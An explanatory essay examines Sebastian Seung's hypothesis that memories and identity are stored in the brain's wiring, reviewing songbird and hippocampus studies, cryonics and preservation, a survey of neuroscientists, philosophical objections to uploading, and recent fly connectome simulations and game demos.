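The first important evidence on the song came from Long, Jin and Fee (2010). In *Support for a synaptic chain model of neuronal sequence generation*, they measured the voltage inside HVC neurons while zebra finches sang. If a slow rise in each neuron's own voltage set the time of its burst, that rise should be visible well before the burst. In a synaptic chain, input from the preceding neurons should instead raise the voltage suddenly. They found a large, rapid rise 5 to 10 milliseconds before the burst and no sign of a slow one. This favours a chain over the slow-rise models, but an electrode inside one neuron can't show where its input came from. Precisely timed input from another brain area could cause the same rapid rise.

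In *EM connectomics reveals axonal target variation in a sequence-generating network* (2017), Kornfeld and colleagues then combined electron and light microscopy to identify the targets of the neurons that time the song. Close to the cell body, the axons of these neurons connected almost exclusively to inhibitory neurons. Farther away, most of the targets were excitatory, and about half of those were other song-timing cells. This showed that the links a chain needs exist at longer range. Earlier electrical recordings had found mostly inhibitory connections between nearby cells, which could have suggested that there was no chain.

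This makes Seung's test more demanding. A dense map of a small piece of HVC would contain many of the local inhibitory connections but cut off much of the excitatory wiring. His sorting method needs a substantial share of the links between song-timing neurons, so the map would probably have to cover most of HVC. Kornfeld and colleagues, who were identifying types of target, did not have such a map, and they did not sort the neurons into a firing order or check an order against a bird's song. Their results fit a chain, but a map in which most of the excitatory links ran backwards or at random could still refute it.

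### Place memories and the labelled cells

Earlier recordings in rats had found that only about 1 per cent of the possible connections between pyramidal cells, the excitatory neurons, existed in the hippocampal region CA3. Sammons and colleagues (2024), in *Structure and function of the hippocampal CA3 module*, measured connections in mice with electrical recordings and electron microscopy and found a rate several times higher. In their simulations, a network wired this densely could complete a memory from a fragment and replay sequences.

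That supports the theory that CA3 stores memories, and it may help a decoder, since each additional connection constrains where a neuron's place field can be. It does not show what the connections store, which in Seung's model depends on their strengths.

Seung's group has since mapped part of CA3. Its 2025 preprint, *Connectomic reconstruction from hippocampal CA3*, covers 1,815 pyramidal cells and more than 55,000 mossy fibres, the axons that bring signals into CA3 from a neighbouring region. It shows that mossy fibre input varies systematically with a pyramidal cell's position. The study concerns this input and the accompanying inhibition, whereas the place maps in Seung's model are in the connections among pyramidal cells. It does not decode place fields. If connections among pyramidal cells vary similarly with the cells' positions, a program that arranges the cells by connection strength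 might reconstruct the anatomy of CA3, which researchers could mistake for a map of a room.

*Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, published by Uytiepo and colleagues in *Science* in 2025, gives the closest look yet at the wiring left by a known learning experience. (An engram is the physical trace of a memory.) The researchers used a genetic technique to permanently label neurons that were active while mice learned an association. About a week later, they examined the tissue with an electron microscope and reconstructed connections from CA3 to the next region, CA1, to test whether neurons that had been active together during learning were now preferentially connected.

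The labelled neurons, which had been active during learning, showed no strong preference for connecting with one another. They had instead gained connections through swellings on their axons that each contact several partners at once, whether or not those partners had been active too. Some individual synapses had also grown, but only at particular inputs and locations.

This counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which a memory is a group of neurons that have wired themselves together. Without the labels, no one could have picked out the labelled neurons on the map by looking for a tightly connected group. It counts less against Seung's model of CA3, in which learning isn't expected to change which neurons are connected, and the enlarged synapses are at least compatible with storage in synaptic strengths. The study also didn't examine the connections within CA3 that his model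 describes. The label is crude too, because it marks cells that were active during a period of learning, and some of them may have had nothing to do with the memory.

Aspirational Neuroscience has offered $100,000 for the first decoding of a non-trivial memory from a static map of synaptic connections. Entrants can't read the memory from recordings of the living brain's activity. None of the HVC or CA3 studies would qualify, because none used a map alone to recover something an animal had learned. Seung's HVC test still looks like one of the more practical ways to try, because the bird's song is known in advance and the predicted firing order is easy to check.

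## From stored memories to identity and uploading

Fifteen months after the essay came out, Seung (2010) had a TED audience chant the title of his talk, *I am my connectome*. He explained that he wanted them to remember it, but added, "I didn't ask you to chant it because it's true". Nobody knew whether the hypothesis was correct, because no technology was powerful enough to test it.

The essay had proposed only that wiring stores memories. In the talk, Seung called memories "the information that makes you, you" and guessed that the connections might also encode personality and intellect. If all of this is right, a connectome contains most of what makes one person different from another.

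Seung had some reasons for taking the idea seriously. Personal identity changes slowly over a lifetime, and so does a connectome, as neurons grow and lose branches and synapses appear, vanish or change size. Experience causes brain activity, which can change connections, so even identical twins end up with different connectomes. Seung compared the activity to water in a stream and the connectome to the stream bed, which guides the water while the water slowly reshapes it. These points make the hypothesis plausible but not much more than that, because a person's face also changes slowly and shows the effects of experience.

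He proposed the same test as in the essay, but with a pianist's memory of a Beethoven sonata in place of a finch's song. Success would show that wiring stores one kind of memory, but not whether memories make a person who they are.

Seung puts the claim more bluntly in his book *Connectome: How the Brain's Wiring Makes Us Who We Are* (2012): "You are your connectome." He distinguishes a conscious self, which shifts from moment to moment, from a stable self that changes only slowly, and writes that the stable one is "invoked by the idea that you are your connectome" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2012). In *The Age of Connectome*, a Scientific American interview about the book, he said that putting down a cigarette changes neural activity, while quitting for life probably changes the connectome. He added that "we are really in the dark" about the stable self, and he still described the storage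 of memory in a material structure as a hypothesis.

### Freezing, pickling and simulating

Seung argued in the talk that if a person is their connectome, then death is the destruction of the connectome. He used this to propose a test of cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that a future civilisation will revive them. Customers were paying about $100,000 for storage in liquid nitrogen in Arizona. Dying and freezing both damage the brain, so Seung suggested trying to map a frozen brain to find out whether the connectome had survived. If it had not, no future technology could recover the memories, and resurrection might work for the body "but not for the mind". If it had, cryonics would be harder to ridicule.

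An intact connectome would remove one objection to cryonics, but it would not show that revival is possible. If the connections could no longer be traced, the conclusion that the memories were lost would still depend on the theory that wiring stores them. Some memories might survive if molecules inside neurons also store them.

The book's last two chapters cover preservation and uploading. Seung compares freezing with plastination, which hardens the tissue in plastic, after which it needs "no special maintenance". Readers disagree about whether he endorses these ideas. The LessWrong forum post *New book from leading neuroscientist in support of cryonics and mind uploading* treats the chapters as an endorsement, whereas Scientific American's *Will You Live Forever or until Your Next Software Release* found that all his conclusions about preservation pointed to obstacles that might be insurmountable.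 The sceptical reading fits the talk better, but in the final chapter Seung is warmer towards people who hope for preservation and uploading, writing that "transhumanism lends meaning to lives that were robbed of it by science".

Researchers have since done something close to Seung's test on a rabbit. Robert McIntyre preserved its brain with aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes the tissue chemically before cooling it. Kenneth Hayworth, who examined the brain with an electron microscope, said in Scientific American's *Can Our Minds Live Forever?* that it looked undamaged and that the connections were easy to trace. This is a good result for preservation under laboratory conditions, but people who die in ordinary circumstances lose blood flow to the brain before anyone can preserve it, and may lose cells and synapses in the meantime.

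Chemical fixation also changes the kind of survival people can hope for. McIntyre compared the preserved brain to a book set in a block of epoxy resin. Nobody can open that book again, but someone might slice it up, scan the pages and print a new one. Cryonics customers can hope that their own brains will work again, while people whose brains are chemically fixed can hope only for a copy. The usual proposal is mind uploading, which would re-create a person's mind as a computer simulation of their brain.

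In 2012 Seung told *Scientific American* that mapping a human brain might take about 40 years, if computing power was the main limit, but that he didn't know whether anyone could then simulate it. He pointed out that having the genome had not enabled biologists to simulate a cell. He thought many people working on brain simulation were "more obsessed with science fiction" than with science.

To get from the 2009 essay to uploading, one has to accept four premises:

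1. A person's wiring stores their memories.
2. Memories and similar learned traits make the person who they are.
3. A preserved connectome keeps enough information to rebuild those memories and traits.
4. A working simulation built from it would be that person.

The essay needs only the first of these, and treats it as something to test.

### Does wiring store memories?

"Wiring" has to include synaptic strength here, because learning changes only the strengths of synapses in Seung's model of CA3. His later account of the connectome allows for this, since one of the four kinds of change he lists in the book is "reweighting", in which existing connections become stronger or weaker.

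Memories might also be stored outside the connections between neurons. How easily a neuron fires depends on its ion channels, the pores in its membrane that let charged particles through. If learning alters these channels, the neuron may fire in response to weaker input even if its connections have not changed. Learning might also cause lasting chemical changes inside the cell, including changes in gene activity, or alter the fatty insulation around axons or the mesh of molecules that surrounds some neurons. A brain could use several of these at once, and some could act as backups for others.

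Memories seem to be stored in something physically stable. People keep them through operations in which surgeons cool the body and stop the circulation, which can silence the brain's electrical activity. But cold also makes mature hippocampal neurons lose their dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit. When the neurons warm up, the spines return in the same places. Something other than the spines must preserve their positions while they are gone, and it might preserve other information too.

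Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists, 33 of them specialists in memory traces, for *What are memories made of?* (2025). Of those surveyed, 70.5 per cent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in neural connections and their strengths rather than molecular or subcellular details. Only 45.6 per cent agreed that a static snapshot of a brain could in principle reveal even one non-trivial memory, such as a password or the route through a maze, and 32.1 per cent disagreed. That snapshot included the states of individual biomolecules, so it contained far more than a connectome.

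The gap between 70.5 and 45.6 per cent implies that at least about a quarter of respondents thought wiring is the main store of memory but did not agree that a snapshot would be enough to read it. Asked what else might be needed to read memories, 46.5 per cent chose recordings of changing neural activity, and 43 per cent chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states. Seung reached a similar position when he proposed combining maps with recordings.

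The response rates were low, at 12.1 per cent for the specialists and 7.3 per cent for the rest, who came from a computational neuroscience conference. Kendziorra also works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in preservation. But the invitation did not reveal the specific questions, which should have limited the number of people who answered because they already had a view on uploading.

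A poll can only measure opinion. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, reviewed the experiments and found that the great majority support a role for synapses, but that conclusive evidence is still missing. Storage in wiring is a good working theory. The mouse engram study found enlarged synapses but no tightly connected group of neurons, which suggests that the theory may be right in a less convenient form than Seung hoped.

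### Do memories make the person?

People with severe amnesia lose many of their memories, but their families still recognise them. Memories alone therefore seem too narrow a basis for identity, which is presumably why Seung added personality and intellect. The connectome also contains wiring that developed before any learning, and this wiring may shape much of a person's temperament.

Daniel Levitin praised Seung's book in *The Wall Street Journal* but objected that one would also need to know "the precise chemical soup du jour in the brain". Seung's idea of a stable self partly answers this objection. A hormone that makes someone irritable for a week doesn't make them a different person, so a description of who they are could reasonably leave it out. Long illnesses are harder to leave out. Christof Koch, reviewing the book for *Nature*, noted that brain diseases can also arise from faults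 in synaptic transmission or inside cells. If such a disease changed someone's personality for twenty years without changing their connections, a description of their connectome would leave out a change to their stable self.

### Does a connectome keep enough?

Seung debated the value of connectomes with the neuroscientist Anthony Movshon at Columbia University in 2012. According to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, Seung argued that a full map could reveal the brain's computations and give insight into perception and memory. Movshon replied that someone who knew every connection still wouldn't understand how the brain turns electrical signals into thought and behaviour.

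Cori Bargmann and Eve Marder gave reasons for this kind of doubt in a 2013 commentary in *Nature Methods*. They drew on small invertebrate circuits whose wiring was already known. Neurons differ in their electrical dynamics, and neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how neurons and synapses behave, can make the same circuit work in different ways. Signals may have several parallel routes through a circuit, and the map does not show which one matters at a given moment. Electrical synapses add more routes, and the fly maps still leave them out. Koch made a similar point about the worm, whose connectome had been available for 25 years without bringing anyone close to reading its mind.

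Josh Morgan and Jeff Lichtman defended connectomics in the same journal that year. They accepted that the maps have limits but argued that they reveal essential features of circuits that researchers could not find otherwise. Seung has more recently defended the field on practical grounds, telling *The Transmitter* that the fly connectome has cut years from the search for neurons involved in a particular behaviour because researchers no longer spend months on dead ends.

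These are good answers to the question of whether connectomes are worth making. But uploading depends on the much stronger claim that the map is enough, and neither reply supports it. Movshon's objection doesn't settle this either, because he was talking about understanding, and someone could in principle simulate every neuron faithfully without understanding how the brain works as a whole. The simulation would still need the electrical and chemical details that the map leaves out.

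The best evidence that wiring can predict a lot about behavior without those details comes from feeding in flies. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes a 2024 simulation by Philip Shiu and colleagues in which every neuron had identical properties. They took the strength of each connection from the map and multiplied it by a single constant chosen by trial and error. Activating the simulated sugar-sensing neurons also activated neurons that help extend the fly's mouthparts. When researchers used living flies to test the model's predictions, silencing neurons it had identified stopped the flies from extending their mouthparts, which showed that the simple model had found the right cells.

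Connectome-based prediction works less well elsewhere. Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin compared such predictions with recordings from the fly's visual system and found that cell types with some similar connections did not necessarily respond to similar things. Clandinin thinks connectome-based simulations can give a sketch of what a brain area does but are unreliable for individual cell types. A memory might well depend on that level of detail.

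Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that a few recordings can make up for much of what a map leaves out, but nobody can record activity in a preserved brain. The neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues seem to have thought such recordings important. They gave a median probability of 40 per cent that someone could in theory build an emulation reproducing an animal's long-term memories from its preserved brain and general data on its species. With recordings made while the animal was alive, the figure rose to 62 per cent. They were split on the easier question of whether a well-preserved brain would keep enough information to decode at least some memories. The median was 41 per cent, but answers clustered around 10 and 75 per cent.

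A preserved brain may retain more information than a connectome contains, because aldehyde fixation should hold most proteins and other large molecules in place. A future scan might therefore recover some of what today's maps omit. That possibility strengthens the case for preservation more than it supports Seung's slogan that a person is their connectome. If uploading worked only because the scan included those molecules, the person would be more than their connectome.

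A simulated person would also have to keep learning. That requires the rules by which experience changes connections, and a map of one moment doesn't contain them. Without those rules, an upload might keep its old memories but be unable to form new ones.

### Would the simulation be the same person?

Suppose all of that works, and a computer runs a simulation that has a woman's memories, makes her jokes and believes it is her. The obvious objection is that it is a copy. If the scan had left her brain unharmed, she would still be sitting in the laboratory, and few people would say she was now in the computer as well. Destroying her brain during the scan would leave only the simulation, but it is hard to see how that could turn a copy into the original. The company could also run two copies of the simulation. Both would remember her life, but they would soon have different experiences, and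 they can't both be the one person she was.

In his final chapter, Seung suggests two ways to judge an upload. The first is a version of the Turing test, in which people who knew the original try to distinguish the simulation from that person. The second is whether the upload feels that it is the same person, compared with the original's stored self-image. Both tests measure resemblance, so they don't answer the objection. Two simulations of the same person would pass equally well, as would one that ran while the person was still alive.

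One response to this problem is to deny that being the original matters. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that we should care about the continuation of our memories, intentions and character, even if the survivor is not strictly the same person. On that view, a good copy may be about as good as ordinary survival, and Seung's tests are roughly the right ones. Seung's description of a person as information, which he offers as a new conception of the soul, suggests a similar view. But no connectome could confirm this philosophical position. It also fits awkwardly with his distinction between the stable self and the conscious self. "You are your connectome" was a claim about the stable self, whereas someone who pays for uploading probably hopes to wake up, which concerns the conscious self.

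### Running a fly's connectome

By 2025 Seung was much keener on simulation. He told *The Transmitter* that recent fly models were the start of "an entirely new field, which is connectome-based brain simulation". That December, Vance (2025) reported in *Connectome Pioneer Sebastian Seung Is Building A Digital Brain* that Seung had founded a company called Memazing. According to the notes to an accompanying podcast interview, Core Memory's *The Next Step Toward Understanding The Nature Of Intelligence* (2025), the company aims to build digital brains in software from maps of animal brains. The notes list as possible results more energy-efficient AI, help with aligning AI with human intelligence, emulations of full human brains and, "perhaps, one day", uploadable minds. That list is the journalist's description and should not be read as a promise by Seung. However, Seung now has a commercial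 interest in simulation, which he did not have when he dismissed its enthusiasts in 2012.

A few months later, the San Francisco company Eon Systems applied the word "uploaded" to a simulated fly brain, shown on video steering a virtual body. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington had begun attaching a worm's connectome to a virtual fly in December, and posted its results about two weeks after Eon's announcement, in response to it. The team used deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error, to train a second network that translated the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs, and the fly walked. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, conceded that the company's model was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

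Worms have no legs, so the worm's wiring can't have contained instructions for six-legged walking. The trained network must have supplied them. A simulated fly's ability to walk is therefore poor evidence that the simulation reproduces a fly's brain, unless the fly walks better or more naturally than the same model with a scrambled connectome or one from another animal.

The same problem affects demonstrations in which developers connected the male fly map to video games within days of its release on 3 September 2026. In one project described by Gizmodo (2026), each frame of the shooting game *Doom* stimulates the fly's sensory neurons, the resulting activity works the controls, and damage to the player triggers two dopamine cells as a training signal. Another developer used the connectome to play *Super Mario 64*, and Mario jumped about and repeatedly bumped into walls. Mineault wrote, "We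 have not uploaded flies." He examined the demos whose code he could find and concluded that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game *Beat Saber* had been overtrained on a single track and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, a flexible program trained on top of the connectome produced most of the behavior.

More careful work followed in November, when Mason McGill of Janelia presented a model at the Society for Neuroscience meeting that connects the map of the fly's nerve cord to a virtual body. According to the Chinese news report *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), McGill's team linked each of 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it and made similar links for thousands of bristles and other sensors. When they prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, a group of neurons running from the brain to the nerve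 cord showed activity similar to that in living flies making the same movements. Activating those neurons directly made the fly turn. Matching internal activity is a much harder test than producing a walk, because many networks can move a leg without working the way a fly's nervous system does.

But turning and feeding are common to flies in general, and uploading requires a simulation to keep what one particular animal learned. A fair test would be to train a fly to avoid a smell that other flies ignore, map its brain, and run the simulation without any training on smells. If the simulation avoided that smell and a simulation of an untrained fly did not, the map would have captured the memory.
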